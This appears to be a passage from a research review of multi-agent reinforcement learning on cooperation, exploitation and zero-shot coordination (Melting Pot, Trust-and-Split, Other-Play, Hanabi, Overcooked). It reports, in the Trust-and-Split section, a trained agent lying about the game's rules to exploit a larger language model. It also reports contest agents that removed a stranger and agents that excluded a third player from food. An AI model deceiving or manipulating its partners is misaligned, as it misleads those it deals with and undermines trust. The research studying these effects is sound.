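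The stag hunt result is even harder to reconcile with a prosocial goal. In Melting Pot's version, a hare hunter earns 2 instead of 3, but a visitor that meets a hare hunter should still hunt hare, whether the visitor is selfish or a group maximiser. So giving up reward for others cannot explain why the prosocially trained agents scored close to random. An agent that always hunted stag would get this result, because it would earn nothing from each meeting with a hare hunter and then leave the game for 200 steps.

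A group maximiser could make the same mistake if it misjudged its partners. With these payoffs, it should hunt stag if the chance that its partner will do so is above 1/4, while the threshold for a selfish agent is 1/2. An agent that had met only stag hunters might need several bad encounters before it stopped expecting its partners to hunt stag, and an episode typically has only about four rounds of encounters. But the prosocially trained agents also earned much less than the others when they visited stag hunters, where they had no need to change their behaviour. Neither a prosocial goal nor a mistaken belief that strangers hunt stag explains that.

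Bach or Stravinsky, another game in the suite, gives similar evidence. Two players earn nothing if they choose different composers. If they choose the same one, they earn 3 and 2, and the composer determines who gets the 3. The pair's total is 5 for either match, so an agent that wanted to help would choose whatever its partner chose. Agents trained on either kind of reward earned between 8 and 11 with their training partners, but the prosocially trained agents earned between 1 and 2 when placed among players that always chose Bach. This failure looks more like a convention that did not fit the new partners than like exploitation, because a player that insists on Bach gains nothing from a mismatch. Leibo and colleagues, however, describe agents in this game as exploitable by defectors.

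Individual rewards also produced conventions. Two of the three groups trained this way earned more than 8 among Bach players but less than 2 among players that always chose Stravinsky. These groups had probably settled on Bach during training, so they did well with strangers who happened to choose it too.

The game of chicken distinguishes a wish to help the group from a habit of being gentle. Two players choose "dove" or "hawk". Two doves earn 3 each, two hawks earn nothing, and a hawk that meets a dove earns 5 while the dove earns 2. Playing hawk against a dove is therefore best for both the player and the pair, whose total rises from 6 to 7. Agents trained on individual rewards earned 70 to 77 when placed among seven unfamiliar agents that played dove, while prosocially trained agents earned 21 to 34.

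Leibo and colleagues found that prosocially trained agents greatly increased the strangers' returns in this game but also slightly increased inequality among the strangers. They think this was probably because the agents added more cooperators. If so, the agents sometimes gave up more than the strangers gained, since a visitor that plays dove rather than hawk against a dove gives its partner 1 more but gets 2 less itself. The strangers' higher returns, which appeared in most of the games where Leibo and colleagues measured them, therefore do not by themselves show that an agent is serving the group.

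An agent with a prosocial goal could look like one with a fixed habit if it knows little about its partners, because it may play dove out of caution. Two hawks earn nothing, so an agent maximising the group's reward should play hawk only if it is more than 7/8 sure that its partner will play dove. A selfish agent needs to be only half sure. To rule out caution as the explanation, a tester would have to check whether the agent can recognise a partner that plays dove.

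### When everyone is a copy of the same agent

The universalization tests show which kinds of cooperation depended on particular partners. In the prisoner's dilemma, prosocially trained agents earned almost as much with copies of a single agent as with their training partners. In Commons Harvest, prosocially trained V-MPO agents earned about 66 in both cases. Agents in these games can cooperate by all doing the same thing.

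In Clean Up, some agents must clean while others pick. The prosocially trained V-MPO agents scored 189 with their training partners but 13.5 with copies of themselves. OPRE's score fell from 73 to 17 and A3C's from 37 to 21. The largest success in the comparison apparently depended on a division of labour between particular agents. Wei and colleagues found one cleaner and one free-rider in every run with pairs of agents, which suggests how such a division can arise.

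A group of copies could still divide the work if each copy watched the others and filled whatever role was missing. An agent with a prosocial goal would try to do this if it could tell which role was missing. But agents trained on individual rewards can have the same weakness. In a chemistry game where players must keep two cycles of reactions running, OPRE agents trained on individual rewards scored 238 with their training partners but only 1.5 in groups made up of copies of one agent.

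### Melting Pot 2.0

Agapiou and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2022 with more than 50 games and more than 250 scenarios. They ran each type of training three times, so a result is less likely to reflect one group's accidental habits. Prosocially trained agents again did worse overall, but they were again the only ones to do significantly better than random in Clean Up.

In the new results, however, prosocially trained agents did best in the stag hunt, the prisoner's dilemma and two versions of Commons Harvest. Collective reward therefore does not inevitably produce the near-random scores of 2021. The new scores are averages over all the scenarios in a game, so agents could still have done badly with hare hunters and made up for it in other scenarios.

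Several things changed between the two studies, and the comparison does not show which of them mattered. The researchers retuned the algorithms and gave two of them a component that keeps large and small rewards on a common scale. The simplest algorithm, a revised A3C, went from last to first in the ranking. The researchers also used new two-player versions of the token games. In most of these, they trained five agents together in varying pairs, so each agent learned with several partners. That variety might have made the agents' cooperation less dependent on any one partner.

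In Coins, none of the agents that Agapiou and colleagues tested learned to cooperate, including the prosocially trained ones, although McKee and colleagues' prosocial agents had. The failure didn't show in the standard scores because a random agent in Coins earns a large negative return, so any agent that does better looks good once returns are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The researchers noticed the problem only by watching the agents play.

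McKee and colleagues tested their Coins agents with 501 human players, whom the agents had never met in training. Players rated the prosocial agents as warmer than the selfish ones in all three studies, and preferred them in the two studies where people compared several agents. Some players described a prosocial agent as too cautious or too nice, and a few said they felt bad about taking its coins. The prosocial agents' restraint seems to have carried over to unfamiliar partners, including some who took advantage of it.

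This is good evidence that the behaviour can last, but it does not establish the agents' motive. In the first study, taking a coin of the partner's colour lowered the pair's total by 1, so an agent maximising that total and an agent with a fixed habit of avoiding such coins would both leave them alone. In the other two studies, the researchers added 2 to every payoff. Taking a partner's coin then raised the total by 3, compared with 5 if the partner took it. An agent that knew of the change and wanted to help the pair would leave the coins its partner was likely to reach but take those that would otherwise go uncollected, while an agent with a fixed habit would leave them all. A record of which coins the agents took could therefore help distinguish the two.

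### The 2023 contest and the ability profiles

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a public competition that used four of the games: Clean Up, the prisoner's dilemma, a berry-planting game and a game about claiming territory. Eight of the 23 teams in the final round beat the best published baseline. The contest is weak evidence about collective reward because most entries built on agents that learned independently.

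One group of researchers did sum the players' rewards. To help with credit assignment, they split an estimate of the players' combined future reward into a part for each agent. They first assumed that all players would cooperate, but in the harvesting and cleaning games the absence of competitors led to unwanted behaviour. They then added background players that went around collecting. This fits the view that agents need to meet selfish players in training, though their report does not isolate the effect of adding these players.

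In the contest, entries with high focal returns often left the strangers with low ones. In one recorded episode of the territory game, two focal agents removed the only stranger and then shared the land. The winning entry used separate rules that its designers had written for each game, including a way to tell focal players from background players, and did no learning. The organisers had wanted agents that achieve their goals while promoting everyone's welfare, and they concluded that several measures of welfare would have discouraged antisocial strategies better than one.

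Tešić and colleagues based their estimates of the entries' social abilities on the organisers' labels for the scenarios. They removed duplicate labels and kept only those that went with lower scores, since a real demand should make a scenario harder. Seven remained, among them reciprocity, forgiveness, following conventions and coping with being a visitor. For each entry, their model estimates a probability $\theta_j$ of having each ability, and a base chance $\rho$ that applies wherever an ability is not needed. The expected score in a scenario is the product of seven factors:

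$$\Lambda = \prod_{j=1}^{7}\lambda_j, \qquad \lambda_j = \begin{cases}\theta_j & \text{if the scenario requires ability } j\\ \rho & \text{if it does not}\end{cases}$$

An entry with a base chance of 0.95 and a reciprocity estimate of 0.6 would have an expected score of about 0.70 in a scenario that requires none of the abilities and about 0.44 in one that requires only reciprocity. Because the factors multiply, strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in another.

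The model represents the top entries' strength in scenarios without social demands as a high base chance. It does not account for which game is being played, so what looks like a social ability may partly be skill at one game. This is a concern because Trivedi and colleagues found that the top two teams did very well in some games and very badly in others. The labels were also sparse, and the model predicted scores poorly for several entries. The profiles do not compare collective with individual rewards.

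### What newer tools make possible

Repeating the original comparison has been difficult. Guo and colleagues point out that training in Melting Pot can take more than 1,000 processors, and that the code for its baseline algorithms is not public. SocialJax provides faster versions of similar games, including Clean Up, Coins, Commons Harvest and the prisoner's dilemma, and open code for the algorithms. On a machine with a single graphics processor, training is at least 50 times faster than in Melting Pot 2.0. Researchers could therefore do many training runs for each reward, whereas the 2021 study did one.

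The suite's agents can train on their own reward, on the common reward, or on mixtures in which a partner's reward counts for a quarter, a half or three quarters as much as their own. A tester could use the mixtures to find out whether agents that give others some weight do better among strangers than agents at either extreme. Both Melting Pot studies suggest that success requires a flexible balance between selfishness and prosociality, but they tested only the extremes.

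In SocialJax, the agents can also either all share one neural network or each have their own. Sharing speeds up training, but Guo and colleagues say separate networks keep the agents from converging on uniform conventions. Sharing also makes training resemble the universalization test, since every player follows the same policy. Comparing the two setups could show whether agents that share a network learn to fill whichever role is missing.

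SocialJax records agents' behaviour as well as their returns. In Coins it counts the coins each agent collects in its own colour, in Commons Harvest the apples left on the map, and in Clean Up the stretches of river that agents clean. Using the Clean Up count with Melting Pot's unfamiliar partners could settle whether prosocially trained agents clean less when committed cleaners are already at work, a question the returns left open.

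## Can agents trained to cooperate avoid being exploited?

Melting Pot's prosocially trained agents could be exploited partly because they had met few defectors in training. Language models trained on a summed reward have the same weakness. A training method called Advantage Alignment mostly removes it by teaching agents to reciprocate, helping partners that have treated them well and withholding help from those that have not. Reciprocating protects the agent, but it lowers the pair's total reward when the partner always defects.

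### The Trust-and-Split game

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, designed a game called Trust-and-Split to study this problem. Two players divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. Each player privately receives a different hand: rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values each coin at 1. Neither can see the other's hand, so they have to talk to find out who values the coins more. Each sends one message, then both state at the same time how many coins they want. If player $a$ claims $p_a$ coins and player $b$ claims $p_b$, then $a$ receives

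$$10 \times \frac{p_a}{\max(10,\; p_a + p_b)}$$

Each player receives its full claim if the claims add up to ten or less, and a proportionally smaller amount if they add up to more. Both players then see the hands and the claims, so a player can find out that its partner lied and respond in the next round.

The pair earns the most if both players tell the truth and the one with the winning hand takes all ten coins. They then earn 100 per round, or 50 each on average, since each player holds the winning hand about half the time. If both always claim all ten coins, each gets five, worth 50 to the player with the winning hand and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5 each.

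Suppose one player (the defector) always claims everything, while the other (the cooperator) claims all ten coins with the winning hand and none with the losing hand. The cooperator then averages 25 and the defector 52.5. A selfish player in the cooperator's position would claim everything too and get 27.5, but the pair's total would fall from 77.5 to 55. A player trying to maximise the group's total would therefore cooperate even with a partner that always defects, as in the standard prisoner's dilemma.

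### Three training rules

Piche and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, by having it play against itself. Their training rules all use a quantity called the advantage, which is how much more reward a player collects from a given round onwards than it does in other games with the same sequence of hands. Training makes an action more likely if its credit is positive and less likely if its credit is negative. With $A^1_t$ for the agent's own advantage in round $t$ and $A^2_t$ for its partner's, the credit under every rule has the form

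$$C_t = A^1_t + w_t\,A^2_t$$

and the rules differ only in the weight $w_t$:

| Training rule | Weight on the partner's advantage |
|---|---|
| Individual reward | $w_t = 0$ |
| Summed reward | $w_t = 1$ |
| Advantage Alignment | $w_t = \beta\gamma \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{\,t-k} A^1_k$ |

Under Advantage Alignment, the weight adds up the agent's own advantages in earlier rounds, with recent rounds counting for more, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the effect. The weight is positive if those rounds went well for the agent, so training reinforces actions that help the partner, and negative if they went badly, so training reinforces actions that hurt the partner.

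Suppose an action lowers the agent's reward by 1 and raises its partner's by 2. The action's credit is always −1 under the individual reward and +1 under the summed reward. Under Advantage Alignment, the credit also depends on the agent's advantage in earlier rounds. With one earlier round and the values used for Trust-and-Split ($\beta = 2$, $\gamma = 0.96$), the credit is about +2.7 if that advantage was 1 and about −4.7 if it was −1.

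Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) derived the rule in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* for agents that each maximise their own return. They assume that a partner chooses an action more often when it expects a higher return from it. If the agent reciprocates good treatment in later rounds, the partner gets a higher return from treating the agent well and does so more often. The formula includes the partner's return because the agent can use it to influence the partner, and Duque and colleagues call the result "self-interested cooperation".

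Piche and colleagues found that when $\beta$ is too large, agents can raise the extra term by doing badly themselves, because the product of two negative advantages is positive. The method also requires access to the partner's rewards during training, although the trained agent plays without seeing them.

### Results with cooperators and defectors

Piche and colleagues trained eight agents under each rule. The agents trained on their individual reward became defectors that claimed all the coins, often after telling the truth about their hands. Llama and Gemma models also became greedy under this rule. The table gives the average reward per round for the Qwen agents.

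| Pair | First agent | Second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two summed-reward agents | 49.9 | 49.9 | 99.8 |
| Summed-reward agent and defector | 17.5 | 50.6 | 68.1 |
| Two defectors | 27.5 | 27.5 | 55.0 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 41.6 | 41.6 | 83.2 |
| Advantage Alignment agent and summed-reward agent | 44.9 | 37.1 | 82.0 |
| Advantage Alignment agent and defector | 26.2 | 30.0 | 56.2 |

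The summed-reward agents cooperated almost perfectly with each other, but defectors took nearly three times as much as these agents did. Duque and colleagues had seen the same pattern in small networks playing a similar game without messages. The summed-reward agents in that game never learned to retaliate.

The exploited agents still raised the group's payoff. A summed-reward agent and a defector earned 68.1 together, compared with 55.0 for two defectors. The summed-reward agent earned 10 less than it would have by defecting, while its partner earned about 23 more.

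The agents could have earned more for the group, however, up to a total of 77.5. If the defectors claimed all ten coins every time, the averages imply that the summed-reward agents received about 3.4 coins when they held the winning hand. They would have received five by claiming all ten, and each coin was worth ten times as much to them as to the defector. An agent that understood the situation and was trying to maximise the group's total would not have given those coins away. The agents may have learned to make claims that worked only with partners that left them the coins, but failing to follow the conversation could have had the same effect.

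Advantage Alignment agents lost much less to defectors than summed-reward agents did. They earned 26.2, which was 8.7 more than the summed-reward agents, while the defectors' earnings fell by 20.6 to 30.0. The pair's total therefore fell to 56.2, barely above what two defectors earned together. The defectors were no longer learning, so punishing them could not make them cooperate and only reduced the pair's total.

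Advantage Alignment agents also did better than the unconditional cooperators they played with, by 44.9 to 37.1. This is partly because two of the eight training runs failed and got the same average reward as agents that always defect. If those two agents treated cooperators roughly as the defectors did, the other six and their partners both averaged about 43. The failed runs could account for nearly all the exploitation in this game.

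In Split No-Comm, a version with three kinds of item, public values and no messages, the Advantage Alignment agents earned 134 on average and the cooperators 102.7. Two runs again ended in defection, but they cannot account for the whole gap, since removing them still leaves about 131 against 114. The training rule does not discourage exploiting a partner that never retaliates, because such a partner keeps helping however the agent behaves.

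### Newly trained exploiters

An agent that copes with existing defectors may still have a weakness that a new opponent could learn to exploit. To look for such a weakness, Piche and colleagues froze an agent and trained another against it, rewarding the second agent only for its own payoff.

Piche and colleagues first trained a new agent against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, set to low reasoning. The agent began to exploit the model after about 50 training steps. One of its tactics was to lie about the rules. When it held scissors against rock, it claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and the larger model accepted this. A new agent also learned to exploit GPT-5 nano, though they tried that only once.

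New agents trained against frozen Advantage Alignment agents learned to cooperate. In one recorded game, an Advantage Alignment agent responded to a greedy claim with its own greedy claim, then returned to cooperation after its partner did. Cooperation was a selfish learner's best reply to these agents, as it is to tit-for-tat, so reciprocity benefited both players here, which it could not do with the frozen defectors.

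The test is stronger than a match against fixed opponents, but a different learning method or a longer search might still find an exploit. The results also come from one family of models. When Piche and colleagues trained a different model, Olmo 3 7B, with the same settings, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text.

Reciprocity is harder in larger groups. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version of the formula for any number of agents, with an extra term for each partner. The weight is the same in every term because it depends only on the agent's own past advantages, so the formula does not direct punishment at the agent that defected. Duque and colleagues nonetheless got good results in Melting Pot's Commons Harvest, where five copies of an agent share an orchard with two overharvesters. Their best agent out of ten scored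 1.63 on a normalised scale, and the next best method scored 0.94.

### Resistance to exploitation and concern for others

Resistance to exploitation and concern for others are separate properties. An agent that always defects is very hard to exploit and does nothing for its partner. The summed-reward agents were easy to exploit, but their partners did very well. Advantage Alignment makes agents resistant through reciprocity, and how much their partners benefit depends on how those partners behave.

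Advantage Alignment belongs to a family of methods called opponent shaping, in which an agent acts to change what its partner learns. An agent can also use this influence purely for its own benefit. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) used it to exploit partners in games including the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, and to reach outcomes that were better for everyone in a stag hunt and a modified prisoner's dilemma.

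An agent could have prosocial goals and still be exploitable. In Trust-and-Split, an agent that maximises the group's reward would go back to cooperating with the frozen defectors once it saw that punishing them had no effect. The Advantage Alignment agents' total of 56.2 with defectors is close to what selfish agents would get. Ten rounds may be too few for an agent to be sure that its partner won't change, so a longer game would give better evidence.

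### Earlier ways to make cooperation conditional

Researchers had been trying to combine cooperation with self-protection for years before they applied the idea to language models. In 2017, Peysakhovich and Lerer proposed consequentialist conditional cooperation, which trains a cooperative policy on the summed reward and a selfish policy on the agent's own reward. During a game, the agent simulates how much reward it would have received so far with a cooperative partner and with a defector, then sets a threshold a little below the cooperative figure. It uses the cooperative policy while its actual reward is above the threshold and the selfish policy when its reward falls below.

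The agent can therefore protect itself without seeing what its partner does. In the game Fishery, two agents fish on opposite sides of a lake and cannot see each other. A young fish is worth 1, but if an agent leaves it alone, it swims across and matures, and is then worth 3 to the other agent. The conditional agents left young fish for cooperators but soon stopped leaving them for defectors.

They also did well in a version of the video game Pong where scoring a point earns 1 and costs the other player 2. On Peysakhovich and Lerer's Safety measure, a purely prosocial policy scored −18.4 and the conditional agent −4.6. But when Peysakhovich and Lerer replaced the certain loss of 2 points with a one-in-ten chance of losing 20, the conditional agent's score fell to −12.2, and its partner earned more by defecting than by cooperating. The method guarantees protection only in the long run, and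 a game of 1,000 steps was too short for the agent to tell whether it was unlucky or had a partner who was defecting.

Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, wanted agents to learn reciprocity without a hand-written rule for switching between cooperation and defection. He argued against training purely prosocial agents because they would never have seen defection, so nobody could guarantee how they would react to it. In each episode, his method randomly sets how much agents share in one another's rewards. Each agent sees only a noisy version of these shares, with its own level of noise. An agent that doesn't know whether its partner is a friend has to judge by what the partner does.

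Baker then tested the agents in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma with no shared reward. They cooperated with each other and defected more often against a partner that always defected than against one that always cooperated. Playing against earlier versions of themselves during training was crucial to this result. When Baker instead had teammates share their rewards almost equally and removed the uncertainty, reciprocity never emerged. This suggests that a plain collective reward leaves agents open to exploitation because an agent that knows its partner's reward is also its own has no reason to learn when to stop cooperating.

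The same training also taught agents to exclude others. In Oasis, a survival game with enough food for two of three agents, agents formed pairs and kept the third away from the food, so their loyalty to a partner did not extend to everyone. In some cases, a single agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in an episode.

A third approach was to vary the partners' preferences and train a selfish agent to respond to them. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, used a version of Social Value Orientation that gives agent $i$ the reward

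$$\hat r_i = r_i\cos\theta_i + \bar r_{-i}\sin\theta_i$$

where $\bar r_{-i}$ is the average reward of the others. An angle of 0° makes an agent selfish, and 45° gives both terms equal weight. For the two-player games, they trained partners at −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°, ranging from slightly spiteful to nearly four times as concerned with the other player's reward as with their own. They froze these partners and trained a new agent against them on its individual reward.

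In the stag hunt, the new agent learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. In chicken it learned the reverse, which is the selfish best response. In the prisoner's dilemma it always defected. Its training partners differed in how often they cooperated, but none made its cooperation depend on the other player's behaviour, so defecting was always the best reply. The new agent then did poorly with test partners that reciprocated. Its overall score was 0.74, slightly below the 0.78 of an agent trained only against selfish partners. To learn reciprocity, an agent therefore needs some training partners that respond to what it does, not just partners with varied preferences.

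### Cooperation without a shared reward

Responsive partners can even lead selfish agents to cooperate. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on their individual rewards in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its games against other learning agents and half against simple random strategies. Each of these strategies had its own chance of cooperating after every possible outcome of the previous round. The agents were not told which kind of partner they faced.

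To do well against the simple strategies, an agent had to work out its partner's strategy and adapt within a single game. This made it vulnerable to extortion, in which a player rewards its partner just enough to make cooperation worthwhile and keeps the larger share. When two agents that had learned to extort played each other, each pushed the other towards cooperating, and with further training they learned to cooperate. When Weis and colleagues removed the simple strategies or told the agents whom they were facing, the agents learned to defect. The agents trained on the full mix of partners cooperated even though each was rewarded only for its own payoff.

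*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) also used no shared reward. Its agent estimates its partner's payoff by calculating what it would expect to receive in the partner's position. A cooperative policy adds this estimate to the agent's own expected return, and a hostile policy subtracts it. In a prisoner's dilemma against a selfish learner, an agent with only the cooperative policy earned 0.7 per round while the selfish learner earned 3.7. Their total of 4.4 was again higher than the 2 that two selfish learners earned together. When the agent could switch to the hostile policy after its partner failed to cooperate, the selfish learner learned to cooperate and the total rose to 5.99 out of a possible 6.

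Switching helped less in CleanUp-Lite, a two-player version of Clean Up. Two selfish learners earned a total of 14. A selfish learner and the switching agent earned a total of 16, and a selfish learner and the purely cooperative agent earned 18, but results varied enough between runs that the order is uncertain. The switching agent got its partner to clean more, but it also tried to zap its partner out of play about twice as often as the cooperative agent.

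## Why do cooperative teams fail with cooperative strangers?

Agents can fail with strangers even when no agent exploits another. In a fully cooperative game, every player receives the same reward, so selfish agents and agents that care about the group have the same interests. Yet teams trained separately on such a game often score close to the maximum on their own and close to zero when their members mix, because each team has learned a different way of working together.

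*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu et al., 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two players who cannot communicate each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same one they earn 1 point, and otherwise they earn nothing. Suppose one team has learned to pull the third lever and another the seventh. Each team scores 1 every time, but a player from the first team paired with a player from the second scores 0 every time, although both would gain from a match. Strangers who pulled levers at random would do better, since they would match one time in ten.

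### How self-play settles on a convention

Renumbering the levers would not change the game. Researchers call such a relabelling a symmetry of the game, and self-play breaks the symmetry by chance. If an agent's partner pulls a lever with probability $p$, the agent earns $p$ on average by pulling it too, so it does best to pull the lever its partner pulls most often. Suppose random starting values lead the partner to pull the seventh lever 12% of the time and each of the others slightly less than 10%. Training makes the agent pull the seventh lever more often, which gives the partner more reason to pull it, until both always do. Another training run may end with both agents pulling any of the other levers.

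Cross-play reveals the problem. Researchers pair agents from separate training runs, without training them any further, and record the scores in a matrix. In this example, three teams have each learned a lever:

| | Team A (lever 3) | Team B (lever 7) | Team C (lever 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Team A** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Team B** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Team C** | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The diagonal holds the self-play scores and the other cells hold the cross-play scores. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the two averages for $S$ training runs. If $M_{ij}$ is the score when an agent from run $i$ takes the first seat and an agent from run $j$ takes the second, then

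$$\overline{SP} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i} M_{ii}, \qquad \overline{XP} = \frac{1}{S(S-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} M_{ij}$$

Here the self-play average is 1 and the cross-play average is 1/3, because teams A and C happen to match. With many teams, the cross-play average would fall to about 1/10. A large gap between the two averages means the agents depend on the partners they trained with.

A small gap is harder to interpret. If every run settled on the third lever, the matrix would contain only ones, but the agents would still fail with anyone who preferred the seventh. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) therefore also pairs agents trained with different algorithms.

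### Early tests with people

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simple version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a dish and serve it, and both get a reward of 20. The researchers trained some agents by self-play, some with a population of learning agents, and some with a rough model of human play built from recordings of people playing together.

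Sixty people then played in five kitchens, each person with one kind of agent. The agents trained with the human model scored higher than the other two kinds in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the other two. The overall difference was statistically significant. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play and population-trained agents usually relied on everyone moving in one direction during a given part of the task. When a person came the other way, the agent kept colliding with them until the person gave way. In another kitchen, self-play agents used only one of the two pots and waited beside it while the person filled the other.

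Hu and colleagues studied the card game Hanabi, in which a team scores up to 25 points by playing cards in order in each of five colours. Players see their teammates' cards but not their own. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) explains that each hint must point out all the cards of one colour or rank in a teammate's hand, and that the team starts with eight hint tokens. Because hints are scarce, a team does better if it gives them extra meanings. In one failed pairing, an agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

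### Other-Play

Hu and colleagues designed a training method called Other-Play to discourage such codes. In ordinary self-play, an agent learns to do well with a partner that uses the labels in the same way. In Other-Play, the partner follows the same policy after a random relabelling. If $\Phi$ is the set of the game's symmetries and $J$ is the expected return, training looks for the policy

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\, J\bigl(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)\bigr)$$

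where $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' parts of the policy and $\phi$ is a relabelling drawn at random.

Suppose that the reward for matching is 0.9 on one of the ten levers and still 1 on any of the others. Self-play settles on one of the nine better levers and gets 1. Under Other-Play, an agent that always pulled the same one of these nine would average only 1/9, or about 0.11, because its partner's lever could be any of them. Relabelling never affects the 0.9 lever because no other lever has the same reward. Other-Play agents therefore learn to pull that lever, and they get 0.9 with one another even if they trained separately.

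In Hanabi, the symmetries are the ways of swapping the colours. Each agent sees its own random recolouring in every game, so no code can depend on a particular colour. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods, using several network designs. Some agents also had to predict whether their cards were playable, which encouraged them to rely on what hints literally reveal.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
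|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With the prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The methods have nearly identical self-play scores, so those scores alone would have given a designer no reason to prefer one method over another.

Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play with two agents, one trained with both additions and a leading self-play agent. People averaged 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random starting values, so a high score in such cross-play does not guarantee good results with people.

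Other-Play removes only the arbitrary choices that the designer knows about, and *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu et al., 2022) points out that finding a game's symmetries is computationally hard. Some codes also still work when the colours are swapped. One of the Other-Play agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which confuses a partner that doesn't know the code. And if all ten levers give a reward of 1, Other-Play cannot distinguish them, so separately trained agents still match only one time in ten.

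The method does seem robust to how programmers implement it. Wolski and colleagues varied details such as the network design and learning rate schedule in Yokai, another cooperative game. Agents from different implementations averaged 4.85 together, compared with 4.89 for agents from separate runs of the same implementation. The researchers first discarded the half of the implementations that did not work reasonably well in self-play.

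### Adding randomness to training

A simpler method now produces better cross-play in Hanabi. Training algorithms commonly include a small bonus for acting unpredictably, called entropy regularisation, so that agents keep exploring. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) increased this bonus well beyond its usual size, then made the trained agents always choose their most likely action.

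One of their examples is a game with three actions and these shared payoffs:

| | Partner picks 1 | Partner picks 2 | Partner picks 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent picks 1** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Agent picks 2** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Agent picks 3** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Self-play teams settle on action 1 or action 2 and earn 2. When teams with different habits mix, they earn −2, so the average across many teams is 0. If the bonus keeps the partner close to random, actions 1 and 2 each earn about 1/3 on average, so the agent learns to prefer action 3, which earns 1 with any partner. Forkel and colleagues prove that with a large enough bonus, an idealised form of training reaches the same policy from any starting point, and that this policy breaks none of the game's symmetries, which the designer does not need to know.

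In two-player Hanabi, raising the bonus from 0.01 to 0.05 increased average cross-play from 15.45 to 24.45, with almost no loss in self-play. In the four-player game, cross-play rose from 0.31 to 24.10.

The method fails when good coordination requires an agent to rely on precise behaviour from its partner. In another of their examples, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob must guess which it is, for a gain or loss of 10. Alice can send a free signal, pay to show Bob the animal, or end the game for a reward of 1. Self-play teams agree on a code for the free signal, but partners from teams with opposite codes lose 10. If showing the animal costs 3, agents trained with a large bonus learn to pay and earn 7. If it costs 8, paying would still earn 2, but they end the game and take 1 because Bob acts too randomly during training for Alice to risk the higher cost. In Yokai, the gap between self-play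 and cross-play closed only when the bonus was so large that the agents could no longer learn to play well. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that the method does not stop free-riding.

### Incompatible conventions or unfamiliar situations?

Some failures in cross-play involve no conflict between conventions. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Dizdarevic and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, and Bob has to guess the animal. Each button has its own two bulbs and lights the odd-numbered one for one animal and the even-numbered one for the other, so Bob can work out the animal whichever button Alice presses. Self-play agents still failed with strangers, because each Bob had learned only about the bulbs that his own partner used. A Bob that trained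 with a randomly acting Alice guessed correctly with all the strangers.

Gessler and colleagues suspected that the same thing was happening in Overcooked. They paired separately trained agents, saved situations from those games, and had each agent practise from these situations with a copy of itself. The agents learned to handle situations that strangers create without ever training with a stranger. Cross-play scores rose from 138 to 193 in one kitchen, from 96 to 198 in the ring-shaped one and from 59 to 140 in a third. The other two kitchens had almost no gap to begin with.

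The researchers conclude that most of the failures in Overcooked occur because training covered too few situations. The evidence is strong for the first of these kitchens, where the gap between self-play and cross-play scores shrank from 61 to 8. In the ring-shaped kitchen, the gap only fell from 118 to 71, because self-play scores also improved. Conventions about which way to walk may account for some of the remaining gap.

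They then designed kitchens where only one cook can see which dish to make, so knowing more situations would not be enough. In Grounded Coordination, that cook can press a button that reveals the recipe but carries a penalty. In Test-Time Protocol Formation, the cooks learn only whether each delivery was correct, so strangers have to work out a code as they play. In Demo Cook, the second cook has to infer the recipe from the ingredients the first one uses. The table gives self-play scores followed by cross-play scores. In Fictitious Co-Play, an agent trains with self-play agents and earlier, less skilled versions of them.

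| Training method | Grounded Coordination (simple) | Test-Time Protocol (wide) | Demo Cook (simple) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 154 / −55 | 194 / −30 | 172 / 36 |
| Varied starting situations | 156 / −17 | 137 / −12 | 170 / 112 |
| Other-Play | 122 / 4 | 175 / −11 | 149 / 47 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 64 / 46 | 95 / 23 | 22 / 1 |

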